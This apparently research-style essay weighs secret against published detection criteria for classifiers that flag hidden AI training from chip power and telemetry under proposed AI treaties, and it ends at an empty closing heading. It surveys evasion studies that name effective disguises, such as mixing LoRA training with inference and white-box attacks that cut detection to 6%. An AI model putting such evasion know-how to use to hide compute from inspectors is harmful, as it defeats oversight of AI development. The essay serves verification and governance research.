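# Secret versus published detection criteria for treaty workload classifiers

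## What a treaty workload classifier does and which parts of it can be secret

A treaty workload classifier is a program that takes a recording of a computer's activity, such as its power draw over a few seconds, and classifies the activity as training an AI model, running a finished one, or work unrelated to AI. Researchers have proposed such programs as one way to check compliance with international agreements on AI, which are themselves still proposals. A typical agreement would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes such runs among the violations a verification system should detect. Inspectors could identify them by reading the code on every machine, but few governments would let a rival read the code of their best AI systems. A meter on the power cable would reveal far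 less about those systems.

Whoever builds the classifier has to decide who may see how it works. If they publish it, the inspected state can check that it is fair, and outside experts can look for weaknesses, but a cheater can also practice evading it in private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a survey of verification methods, briefly covers both sides and tentatively suggests that states open some details of their checks to public vetting and keep others confidential, but it is hard to decide which details to publish.

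### Training and inference

For this purpose, an AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating a cycle. The computer runs examples through the model (the forward pass), measures how wrong the output is, works backwards to find how each weight should change (the backward pass, which yields one "gradient" per weight), and updates the weights. Inference is the use of the model after training. The computer takes in a question, runs the forward pass, and produces an answer piece by piece. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) considers a treaty that restricts large training runs but allows inference, so that a state could keep using the models it already has.

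Training and inference leave different physical traces. Training includes backward passes, which take about twice as much arithmetic as forward passes and so use more energy. It also repeats the same cycle, which makes the power draw rise and fall regularly. The chips in a large training run also have to keep exchanging gradients. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculated this traffic for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. A group of 128 chips training that model must send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. The same group doing inference takes in text at roughly 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

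These gaps can shrink. Scher and Thiergart think newer training methods could probably cut the gradient traffic ten-thousandfold. They also expect that a state could make training look like inference by running it perhaps 20% less efficiently, and they think a determined government would accept that loss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a more fundamental worry that, as models gain more of their ability from inference-time computation, the distinction between training and inference may stop being a sensible basis for a rule.

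### One recording, from sensor to inspector

The classifier is one part of the detector, which is the whole chain from sensor to verdict. Kimpson (2026) built a small, easy-to-follow version of this chain in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

A classifier starts with a sensor. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a chip that data centres use for AI, and sampled the current almost 200,000 times a second. Rahman and Tajdari instead took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists other sources, such as the contents of the chip's memory, the instructions it receives and the traffic between chips. An inspector would learn more about the work from these, but they would also expose more of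 the owner's secrets.

The readings then travel down a data channel and must arrive unaltered. The threat model in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a meter that nobody can forge, but lets the operator control the machine's workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states. Rahman and Tajdari need a stronger guarantee because their counters sit inside the operator's chips. Protecting the classifier makes no difference unless some hardware mechanism stops the operator from switching the counters off, changing their values or feeding in invented readings.

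The next part is the features, which are the quantities the classifier uses. Kimpson cuts the recording into five-second windows and reduces each window, about a million samples, to 25 numbers that describe the rhythm of the current but not its overall size. A fitted program turns the features into a score. Rahman and Tajdari use a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average power is above a certain number of watts, and then casts a vote. The parameters are the numbers set by fitting, such as the cut-off in each test.

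A window is flagged when its score is above the threshold. Kimpson scored permitted work on a separate day and set the threshold so that 5% of those windows scored above it. An alarm is raised only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can move the threshold without refitting anything, and that different users would want different thresholds. A regulator looking for secret training would set it low and accept false alarms, while a company renting out computers would set it high to avoid bothering its customers.

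People have to follow up on an alarm, because it is not proof of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that five loads involving no training were classified as training in at least 97% of traces under each of three decision rules. The detector had picked up a schedule that resembled training. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to such ambiguous findings. The inspecting side (the other treaty party or an international body) asks for clarification, then investigates the suspect site more closely, then requests more intrusive access. In extreme cases, it could demand that the machines be switched off while it investigates.

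### Detection rate and false alarm rate

A detector can miss prohibited training or flag permitted work. Its detection rate is the share of prohibited workloads it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of permitted workloads it flags.

Suppose inspectors check 10,000 recordings, of which 100 come from secret training and 9,900 from permitted work. With a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 3%, they get 95 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so only about one alarm in four is real. Now they raise the threshold until the detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate 1%. That gives 80 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are now real, but 20 recordings of secret training have slipped past instead of 5. (The rates are invented, though 3% is close to the 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari measured on work that nobody had tried to disguise.)

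The problem is worse when cheating is rare. If only one of the 10,000 recordings is of training, the 3% setting produces about 300 false alarms and at most one real one. Continuous monitoring of one chip yields 17,280 five-second windows a day, and a 3% false alarm rate would flag about 518 of them even if nobody cheated, which is why Kimpson waits for three flags out of five.

### Fitted examples, recorded signatures and a hybrid

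Scher and Thiergart describe two things the classifier could compare a recording with. The choice matters for secrecy because the inspecting side would have different things to hide in each case.

Scher and Thiergart describe what they call the default approach, in which one country runs many examples of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, labels them, fits a classifier and applies it to the other country's chips. They doubt that this would work reliably. The other country may use different models, software or even chips of its own design, so the examples may not resemble its workloads. Its engineers can also run any code they like to fool the classifier.

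Scher and Thiergart's alternative is to record a signature for each approved workload. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the machines are doing approved work (such as inference with one particular model on one particular cluster) and record what that work looks like from outside. After that, they only compare new measurements with the signature. If the two stop matching, they inspect the code again and find either a violation or a new workload that needs its own signature. This makes hidden training harder to disguise, because it must resemble one specific job rather than just look unlike training. The drawback is that inspectors need access to the code every time the approved work changes much. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might have to live on site, with limits on their contact with home.

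Baker and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the inspecting side runs the declared workload itself, on similar chips in a secured cluster, and uses that signature as the reference. This avoids recording a reference on the operator's machines, but the signature must carry over from one set of chips to another, and they worry about hardware with hidden backdoors. They treat plain workload classification as a supplement to stronger checks, because they think labels as coarse as "training" or "inference" cannot fully meet any of their goals for verification.

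The inspecting side makes every part of a classifier fitted to examples, so it could keep nearly all of it secret. Signatures recorded at the operator's site are much harder to hide, because the operator knows which job ran and when, and could record the same job itself. The operator could also spoil the reference, since Kimpson found that training during the recording can leave the check unable to detect training. The inspecting side can still conceal the features and the threshold used in the comparison. In the hybrid, the inspecting side controls the recordings, but the operator can still run the declared job at its own site and get something close to them.

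### How much a cheater may know

A classifier can be partly secret. At minimum, a cheater knows the treaty text and that some check exists. One who also knows the sensor and the features can buy similar equipment, train a stand-in classifier and practise on it, hoping that whatever fools the stand-in will fool the real one. A cheater may also learn from verdicts. Whenever inspectors ask about a workload, the cheater learns that it raised an alarm, and a week without questions is some evidence that nothing did.

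A cheater with white-box knowledge, the highest level on the scale, knows the classifier's features, parameters and threshold. It can try disguises on an exact copy until one passes, and nobody outside its facility will notice the failures. Rahman and Tajdari tested evaders with and without this advantage, and detection of the hardest white-box disguise fell to 43%. Their white-box evaders had examined earlier versions of the classifier, which is probably the realistic case. The inspecting side may have fitted a new classifier by the time the cheater acts, so the version the cheater has seen is called the exposed classifier.

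### What could be hidden, and from whom

Seven parts of a detector could be kept secret. One is the cryptographic key that a device uses to sign its readings, so that anyone can tell if somebody altered them in transit.

| Part | Inspected state | Other party or inspecting body | Third states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor type | Must see it, because it hosts the device | Must see it | Need it to trust the readings | Could see it at little cost |
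| Feature list | Wants it, to know what the readings reveal about its models | Needs it to run the classifier | Need it to judge an accusation | Useful to outside testers |
| Parameters | Needs them only to rerun a disputed verdict | Needs them to run the classifier | Perhaps a few experts during a dispute | No need, except for outside testing |
| Threshold | Needs to know that nobody has moved it | Sets it | Need it to judge how strong an alarm is | The two error rates would tell them more |
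| Evasion examples used in fitting | Should not see them, since gaps in the collection point to untried disguises | Only the people who fit the classifier | Perhaps a few reviewers | No need |
| Schedule and choice of machines | Only when inspectors arrive | Only the people who make the choice | Afterwards, to check that it was fair | Afterwards, if at all |
| Cryptographic keys | Its own secret keys only | Its own secret keys only | Only the public keys that check signatures | Only the public keys that check signatures |

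The sensor is the easiest case because it sits in the inspected state's building, and that state will reasonably suspect that a rival's sealed box is there for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore want all parties to use the same device, as simple as possible, with an open design that everyone has vetted.

The feature list is more contested. Baker and colleagues point out in favour of openness that a state that knows which tests the inspecting side will run can work out what information should leave the building and check that nothing else does. Elsewhere they concede that showing a state the tests makes them easier to cheat. One compromise they mention is to keep the test secret but let it output only pass or fail, which leaves little room for smuggling out other information.

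The inspecting side could keep the threshold secret but fixed by publishing a commitment, a short code computed from the secret file. If the file were changed later, it would no longer match the code. The schedule is unusual because its secrecy matters mainly before a measurement. It has to be unpredictable so that nobody can remove evidence in advance, but once the inspectors have left there is much less reason to hide where they went.

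### When each side inspects the other

Under an AI treaty between major powers, inspection would probably be mutual. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the United States and China each verifying the other's compliance. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements require a state to demonstrate its own compliance while it checks everyone else's. Most inspection is one-way. A tax office, for example, can keep its selection rules secret because the shops it audits do not audit it in return.

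The simplest form of secrecy would be for the United States and China to agree on one classifier and hide it from everyone else. This fails because each country's inspectors need a copy to check the other's machines. Both governments would then have white-box knowledge of the detector they would have to evade in order to cheat. The classifier would be secret only from academics, journalists and third states, who are not bound by the treaty.

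The two governments could share the sensor and the features and each fit a private classifier. A cheater would then have to practise on a stand-in again, but each government would have to accept alarms from a program that its rival wrote and that it has never seen. They could instead give the secret parts to a custodian, such as an international body. Baker and colleagues think states would more readily believe that a third party is acting in good faith, though such a custodian might take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

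Or they could publish the whole classifier and hide only the random draw that decides which machines the inspectors check and when. The draw can stay secret from both governments until the last moment. It helps most when a disguise takes a lot of resources to keep up, because a cheater whose disguise is reliable and takes few resources can run it on every machine all the time.

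## How much detection depends on the cheater not knowing the classifier

Publishing a classifier does little harm if reading it doesn't help a cheater hide training. Two research teams have built classifiers and then tried to fool them, and one team gave its evaders the classifier's inner workings. Later papers usually cite a detection rate of 43% to 87% from that study. This is not the rate for a classifier the cheater has seen, though it is easy to misread that way.

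### Five rounds of disguise and refitting

Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a data-centre chip. The runs took about 117 chip-hours. Training accounted for 867 of them, and in 421 of those the researchers tried to disguise it as something else. They turned each 5-to-60-second stretch of readings from the nine counters into 166 features for their random forest. Across the whole collection, 98.2% of the forest's judgments about whether a chip was training were correct. But the data used to fit it usually included other runs of the same workload, so that figure does not reliably predict its accuracy on a new disguise.

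Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds. In each round they wrote new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weak points, measured how much of the disguised training it still caught, and then refitted it with the new disguises among its examples. They also tested the refitted classifier on unfamiliar disguises by leaving one family out of the examples and fitting it to everything else.

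| Round | Disguises | Detection rate before refitting | Detection rate after refitting, with the tested family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the work between chips | 71–100% | 100% |
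| 5 | White-box strategies | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, in all five rounds. The numbers in the table therefore reflect how well the classifier handles disguises it has not seen before.

In round 5, the evaders could examine the classifier from round 4. Some looked for blind spots in how it computed its features, while others kept a copy of it running and used its score to guide their evasion. The most successful tactic escaped detection 94% of the time.

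### What the 43% to 87% measures

The exposed classifier caught between 6% and 100% of training in round 5, depending on the white-box strategy. The 43% to 87% range comes from a separate test. After the white-box round, Rahman and Tajdari refitted the classifier and tested the new version on white-box disguises that were missing from its examples. The evaders had studied the round 4 version and never saw its replacement. The rise in the lowest detection rate from 6% to 43% is therefore evidence for the value of replacing an exposed classifier, and the 43% does not apply to a classifier that evaders have studied.

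Even as a measure of replacement, the comparison is rough. The 87% is an average over eight variants of a strategy that mixes ordinary training with inference. The 43% is an average over three variants that instead mix inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Weighting the two averages by their number of variants gives about 75%. The 6% is the worst result for any white-box tactic, so comparing it with an average may exaggerate the recovery.

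When Rahman and Tajdari refitted the classifier, they also added features describing memory use, because one evader had learned to fake the memory measurements the old classifier used, and they collected more examples of permitted inference on data-centre chips. When they left out one white-box family, the examples still included the other. An inspecting side that refitted its classifier without new features or examples might gain much less.

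Comparing rounds 4 and 5 doesn't isolate the effect of white-box knowledge, because the disguises changed too. The lowest detection rate before refitting was 71% in round 4 and 6% in round 5, after the evaders gained that knowledge. But evaders without it sometimes did just as well. Round 1 also had a low of 6%, though against a classifier that had never been exposed to a disguise. After refitting, the classifier caught only 59% of training under one round 1 disguise it had not been exposed to, compared with 87% for the white-box strategies that used ordinary training.

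The evaders in rounds 1 to 4 already knew a lot about the classifier, because Rahman and Tajdari had built it themselves and aimed each new disguise at its known weaknesses. A foreign government with no view of the classifier might have done worse, in which case the study understates the value of secrecy. The study would also understate that value if a determined state with white-box knowledge could do better than two researchers did in one round.

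A treaty would most need evidence about large training runs, which use many chips. The refitted classifier caught at least 99.6% of training under each of the four multi-chip disguises, even with the tested family left out. But none of those disguises was a white-box strategy, so it is unknown how well an informed evader could hide a run across many chips.

### Four disguises and a current probe

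In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a sensor that the operator does not control, a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. It sampled the current about 10 million times a second. Their 930 undisguised recordings, each five seconds long, cover 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest using 30 features classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models it had not seen.

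They then made 680 recordings of training disguised using four methods, and tested the classifier in three settings. In the first, it was trained only on undisguised work. In the second, it was also trained on three of the four disguises and tested on the fourth. In the third, it was trained on all four disguises, but not on recordings of the language model under test. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals across the 17 models.

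| Disguise | No disguises seen | Other three seen | All four seen, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference, extra rule added | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

LoRA mixed with inference was again the hardest to catch. The weight update takes up only about 1% of the recording, and the random forest's features describe the recording as a whole, so they hardly change. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a check called a rescue rule. It searches recordings labelled as inference for the brief, deep dip in current that comes with a weight update, and relabels them as training if it finds one. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their original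 recordings, but it did add some on recordings they hadn't used to set the threshold.

Gargiulo and Kulp describe four fixed disguises and no stage at which an evader checks a disguise against the detector and tries again. They say the attacks are not a comprehensive test. The rescue rule has faced an even weaker test, because they designed it after studying the disguise and no evader has had a chance to respond. Someone who knew about the rule would know which event to blur, though perhaps not how to blur it without giving up much of the training. Until somebody tries, the 98% to 100% result applies only to evaders who do not know the rule exists.

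The two studies together make the 43% look less like a penalty for exposure. Gargiulo and Kulp's evaders had no stated access to the classifier, and yet the version that had seen the other three disguises caught only 48% to 88% of LoRA mixed with inference. Rahman and Tajdari's white-box evaders used the same basic disguise and met a 43% detection rate. The sensors and recording lengths differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but I suspect the disguise explains a good deal of the low figure. (Gargiulo and Kulp give Rahman and Tajdari's average on unfamiliar strategies as 98.2%. The correct average is 92.2%, or 95.2% without the white-box strategies.)

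The table also helps show which secrets are worth keeping. The classifier did worse on unfamiliar disguises than on unfamiliar language models. A cheater might therefore gain more from learning which disguises the inspecting side has never seen than from learning the classifier's parameters.

### The experiment nobody has run

No study has tested the same evader, making the same effort, against the same classifier both with and without knowledge of the classifier. The evasions that Kimpson tested did not adapt to the detector. Without that comparison, nobody can quantify how much detection depends on secrecy.

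The experiment would start with one classifier and one training job that every evader has to finish, for example by bringing a model to a set score on unseen text. All evaders would get the same chips, the same number of attempts and the same deadline. Only their information would differ:

- the treaty text and the type of sensor
- the feature list as well, with permission to fit a stand-in classifier
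- the feature list plus an alarm or no-alarm verdict after each attempt
- the complete classifier, including its parameters and threshold

It is hard to measure how much knowing the classifier helps an evader by testing the same person with and without that knowledge. Someone who has seen the classifier cannot forget it, and someone who first attacks it without seeing it has had practice by the second attempt. Researchers can avoid both problems by using an automated search program, since they can give identical copies different information and count every attempt. Separate human teams would still be worth including because people may find blind spots that the program misses.

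The researchers would then score fresh recordings from every evader at the same false alarm rate, because a lower threshold could otherwise be mistaken for a better detector. They would also record how much training speed each evader gave up. Even if white-box knowledge did not help an evader hide better, it might let the evader give up less speed, and detection rates alone would not show this.

Each finished disguise should also be tested against several replacement classifiers: one refitted to the same examples with different random choices, one fitted to new examples, and one with new features. In an invented example, the exposed classifier catches 30% of training by white-box evaders and 75% by evaders who know only the sensor, so secrecy adds 45 percentage points to the detection rate. If a plain refit catches 70% of the white-box evaders' training, the inspecting side can recover from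 a leak just by refitting. If it catches 35%, the evaders have learned something about hiding training in general, and the inspecting side needs new examples or features.

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests of unfamiliar strategies, average detection ranged from 59% to 100% across the 18 families without white-box access. Two white-box families are too few for a reliable average when detection varies that much, however many hours of telemetry they supply.

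Much of the material already exists. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and the code for their workloads, and Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 of their recordings. The evaders cannot adapt recorded workloads to a detector, though, so they would need a live chip with a sensor attached.

### Disaster or starting assumption

Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the governing agency and stealing the classifier. The evaders they had in mind were customers renting chips from a cloud company and operators of regulated data centres. The comparison fits these evaders because the system can work without either group seeing the classifier.

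A rival state may not need to steal the classifier. If the treaty gives it to both sides so that both can check it, the starting assumption is that a cheater has white-box knowledge, and any remaining secrecy has to come from something else, such as the inspection schedule. This is similar to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

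I think this reply is right about treaties that disclose the whole detector. But some treaties might let each government keep a private classifier. The disagreement is therefore partly about what states would agree to, which can't be settled by testing chips.

Which of Rahman and Tajdari's numbers applies also depends on how the cheater got the classifier. After a theft, the inspecting side can refit it, leaving the thief with an old version. The 43% to 87% is a reasonable first guess for that case. If the treaty requires the inspecting side to hand over every new version, the cheater always has the current one, and the closest measurement is the 6% to 100% for the exposed classifier. That might be too pessimistic, because the round 4 classifier had not been trained on any white-box disguises, and one developed in the open could be trained on years of them. Rahman and Tajdari want more white-box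 rounds, to learn whether classifiers become more resistant or an informed evader can always win.

The case for publishing the criteria rests on a physical constraint. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an evader can move the extra energy that training needs around, or do less training, but cannot avoid it. Yet their classifier had used energy features since round 3, and a white-box evader still reduced its detection rate to 6%. The constraint may therefore make training harder to hide without ensuring that inspectors detect it.

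On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, their disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, so a job of 100 days would take between about 139 and 326. That would probably deter a company, but a government that badly wanted the model could wait or use more chips. Extra sensors could make disguise harder still. On one desktop computer, several of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises kept the main processor so busy that the machine, excluding its graphics chip, drew 180 to 230 watts, against 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work. The graphics chip's own counters did not register this extra power, but a meter at the wall socket did.

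*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes a white-box setting, in which the operator knows the detector, the parameters, the threshold and the meter's specification. The detector follows the rhythm of training in a building's power draw, even as that rhythm drifts. It caught at least 95% of training in 43 of 46 simulated settings, which covered eight kinds of disguise. A simpler test that looks for a fixed rhythm did much worse against the same disguises, missing up to 88% of five-minute recordings. The design of the detector therefore mattered a great deal even with the operator's knowledge held constant.

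The strongest disguise hid training from the better detector in 73% of five-minute recordings, but small-scale training with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. These results are encouraging for publishing the detection criteria, but the power data are simulated and there was no comparison with an operator who didn't know the classifier.

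The 87% may also overstate how well the detector works. It is an average over 200 runs whose rhythms the simulation picked at random, and the runs that escaped detection had rhythms in a particular range. In 25 of those escaped runs, the test would probably never have raised an alarm, however long the inspectors watched. An operator who knew how the detector worked could choose one of those rhythms before starting.

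## Kerckhoffs's principle applied to a detector

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher that a whole army could use for years. One was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that officers must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

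Kerckhoffs objected to ciphers that depended on secret equipment, meaning tables, code books and machines. Officers would still have to hide the key. His reason was that an army has to hand out many copies of its equipment and could lose one in any battle, even if every officer is loyal. He reports that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

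Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) built the same rule into the mathematics of ciphers. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows every way the system could scramble a message and how likely each one is, but not which one the sender picked. He called this "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. Secrecy then comes only from the enemy's uncertainty about which key the sender used, so a cipher with just one possible key provides none.

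This works well for ciphers because keys are easy to make and hard to guess. A modern key might be 128 random binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. An attacker who tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one. If somebody steals the key, the owner can generate another in a fraction of a second without redesigning the cipher, and the thief knows nothing about the new key.

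*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, adds that users can have different keys in different places, so losing one key does limited damage. It also points out that armies sometimes have no key to hide. A troopship has to cross the ocean by some route, and the navy can only keep that route secret.

### Which parts of a detector behave like a key

In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) concludes that every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so there should be few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Most secrets in a detector are hard to replace.

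| Secret | Chosen at random? | Odds of a correct guess | What it takes to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Yes | Known and tiny | A new random number |
| Random draw | Yes | Known, but not tiny | A new draw |
| Threshold | No | Unknown, but better if the cheater knows the false alarm rate | A different threshold, which changes both error rates |
| Parameters | Only slightly | Unknown | New recordings |
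| Feature list | No | Unknown, though published designs are a good start | New research, perhaps a new sensor |
| Evasion examples | No | Unknown | Inventing and recording new disguises |

The classifier's parameters make a poor secret key. Fitting sets them to the values that best separate the example workloads, and those workloads differ for physical reasons, such as the extra energy that backward passes use. A cheater with similar chips can measure the same differences.

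A large number of possible settings adds little secrecy if the real ones follow a pattern. Shannon's example is a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but English is so regular that about 30 letters of coded text are usually enough to determine the right one. A forest of 400 decision trees has many more possible settings, but the physics of the chips rules out nearly all of them.

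The cheater may not even need the same model of chip. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted a classifier on one data-centre chip and tested it on another, its accuracy was consistently above 90%. A gaming computer would be a poor substitute, because classifiers fitted on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre ones. These results show that the differences between training and other work carry over from one data-centre chip to another, but not that a disguise that fools one classifier will fool another.

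Replacing the parameters takes new recordings. Rahman and Tajdari's 117 chip-hours of recordings would cost roughly $350 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. An inspecting side could afford that every month, but a cheater could just as easily afford to fit a stand-in for the detector. The greater expense for both is probably people who can invent disguises. Unlike with a cipher key, a thief who has studied the old parameters also knows something about the new ones, since both describe the same chips. This may be part of why refitting raised Rahman and Tajdari's lowest white-box result only to 43%.

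The enemy may help choose the threshold, which does not happen with a cipher key. In Kimpson's signature check, the inspecting side sets the threshold using recordings of the operator's machines. When training made up about 5% of those recordings, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero. The check still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so testing it only on such training would not have revealed the problem.

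An inspecting side could create something more like a key by fitting several classifiers and picking one at random for each inspection. This is consistent with Shannon's theory, in which he treated uncertainty about the type of cipher as part of the key. But a choice among five classifiers is a very small key. A cheater would guess the right one one time in five, and a disguise that passes all five would work whichever one was picked.

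The random draw is the closest match to a cipher key. Suppose inspectors check 100 of 10,000 machines each day. Any one machine has a 1% chance of being checked, and a cheater can't use yesterday's list to predict today's. Making a new draw takes almost no effort. But a single draw is much easier to beat than a cipher key, since a cheater who uses one machine for a day has a 99% chance of avoiding a check. Inspectors therefore have to rely on repeated draws.

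### Who finds the weaknesses first

Secrecy slows down cheaters, but also anyone trying to find and fix the classifier's weaknesses. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, argues in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004) that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. He writes that software companies used to deny flaws in their products and leave them unfixed until people began routinely publishing them.

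Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) shows that, under certain assumptions, secrecy slows attackers and testers in ways that cancel out. His model is about software bugs, but a disguise that a classifier misses is a similar kind of weakness. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance of finding another weakness in the next hour is about K/t, where K depends on the system's initial quality. Suppose that closing the system makes weaknesses λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software.) If the testers also work on the closed system, their t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours of open testing, so they leave more weaknesses behind. This offsets the attacker's slower search, and the attacker's chance per hour is about K/t whether the system is open or closed.

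For example, with K = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a weakness in the open system. In the closed system, the same testing is equivalent to 2,000 hours of open testing, so an attacker who could see inside would need only about 2,000 hours. An attacker who can't see inside is five times slower and also needs about 10,000 hours.

A classifier that one government fits and keeps to itself breaks this symmetry, because the government's testers can see inside it and the cheater can't. Anderson's model then gives a rough rule for when to publish. Say the government's testers put in T hours, and outside researchers would add U hours if they could see the classifier. The cheater's chance per hour is K/(λT) if the classifier is secret and K/(T + U) if it is public. Publishing is better when U > (λ − 1)T, so with λ = 5, outsiders would have to do more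 than four times as much testing as the government.

Only a few small teams have published tests of this kind, so a well-staffed inspecting side would probably do better to keep its classifier private. That could change if more people ran such tests, or if outside testers were much better than the inspecting side's own. Anderson notes that a vendor's hired evaluators are often much worse at this than outsiders who try to break the released product. Nobody has measured λ for disguised training.

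The answer is different if both governments hold the classifier. The cheater can then inspect it whether or not it is published, so secrecy only excludes outsiders who might have fixed it. The chance per hour is K/T if the two governments keep the classifier between themselves and K/(T + U) if they publish it. On this model, governments should publish a classifier that both sides already have.

Anderson's result assumes that a system has many independent weaknesses, which people find at random and fix immediately. Disguises are probably not independent, because many exploit the same few features. His own example of related flaws is the processors banks used to protect cash machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry looked at them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. A secret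 classifier might be similarly vulnerable if its record is clean only because nobody has seriously tried to beat it.

It is also doubtful that flaws in a shared classifier would be fixed quickly. A state that finds a way to disguise a workload from the classifier has a reason not to report it, since it may want to use the disguise one day. Anderson mentions that the US government prefers to hear about flaws in some products first, so that its agencies can exploit them for a while.

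More testing also has limits, because the cheater needs only one disguise that works. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has spent a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having fixed that one. There are surely far fewer than a million really different disguises, since they all have to get the same training done, but nobody knows how many.

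### A hidden pit and a hidden camera

Hiding a defence works best when attackers get one try, learn little from it and can't tell each other what they learned. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, makes this argument in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but later ones see the hole and walk around it. The camera can keep working for years because trespassers don't notice it.

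A detector is much like a surveillance camera, and Swire thinks surveillance has the best claim to secrecy. But under a treaty, a cheater can practise on a stand-in for the classifier as often as it likes, and Swire expects secrecy to fail when attacks take little effort and can be repeated. How badly it would fail here depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real classifier.

Inspectors also have to act on what they see, which can reveal the secret criteria. Swire points out that publishing a hidden camera's pictures gives the camera away, and that trespassers can work out its position from the angle. Intelligence agencies get around this with cover stories. When Britain decoded the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, and Germany kept using codes that Britain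 could read. An international inspectorate could hardly do the same, because it would have to lie to a treaty member about why its inspectors had come.

Swire's later article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users run the same system and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or order them all to install a fix. An army can do both, so disclosure by an army mainly helps the enemy. An inspectorate that runs its own detectors is in a similar position. It can send a new version to every site without telling anyone else, so it can fix a weakness without publishing it.

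But inspectors also need other countries to believe them, whereas most armies don't have to prove to third parties that their defences work. Swire warns that in wartime a defender should assume the enemy has learned of any known flaw. A government that has decided to break an AI treaty would probably try about as hard to find a detector's flaws.

The strongest argument for some secrecy is that it can add a layer of protection. *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that people take the phrase "no security through obscurity" too far, although its writer helped to popularise it. Secrecy makes an attacker do more work, and the probing needed to get past it may give the attacker away. It is a mistake to make secrecy the main protection, because little protection remains once the secret is out.

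For a treaty, this would mean publishing one classifier that is meant to hold up on its own and keeping a second one private. A cheater could practise against the published classifier until a disguise passed. The cheater would then have to trust that the disguise also beats a classifier it has never seen, or try the disguise on a monitored machine and risk an alarm. The private classifier is useful as long as the cheater is unsure about it, even if it is not much better than the published one.

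### How a hidden classifier becomes known

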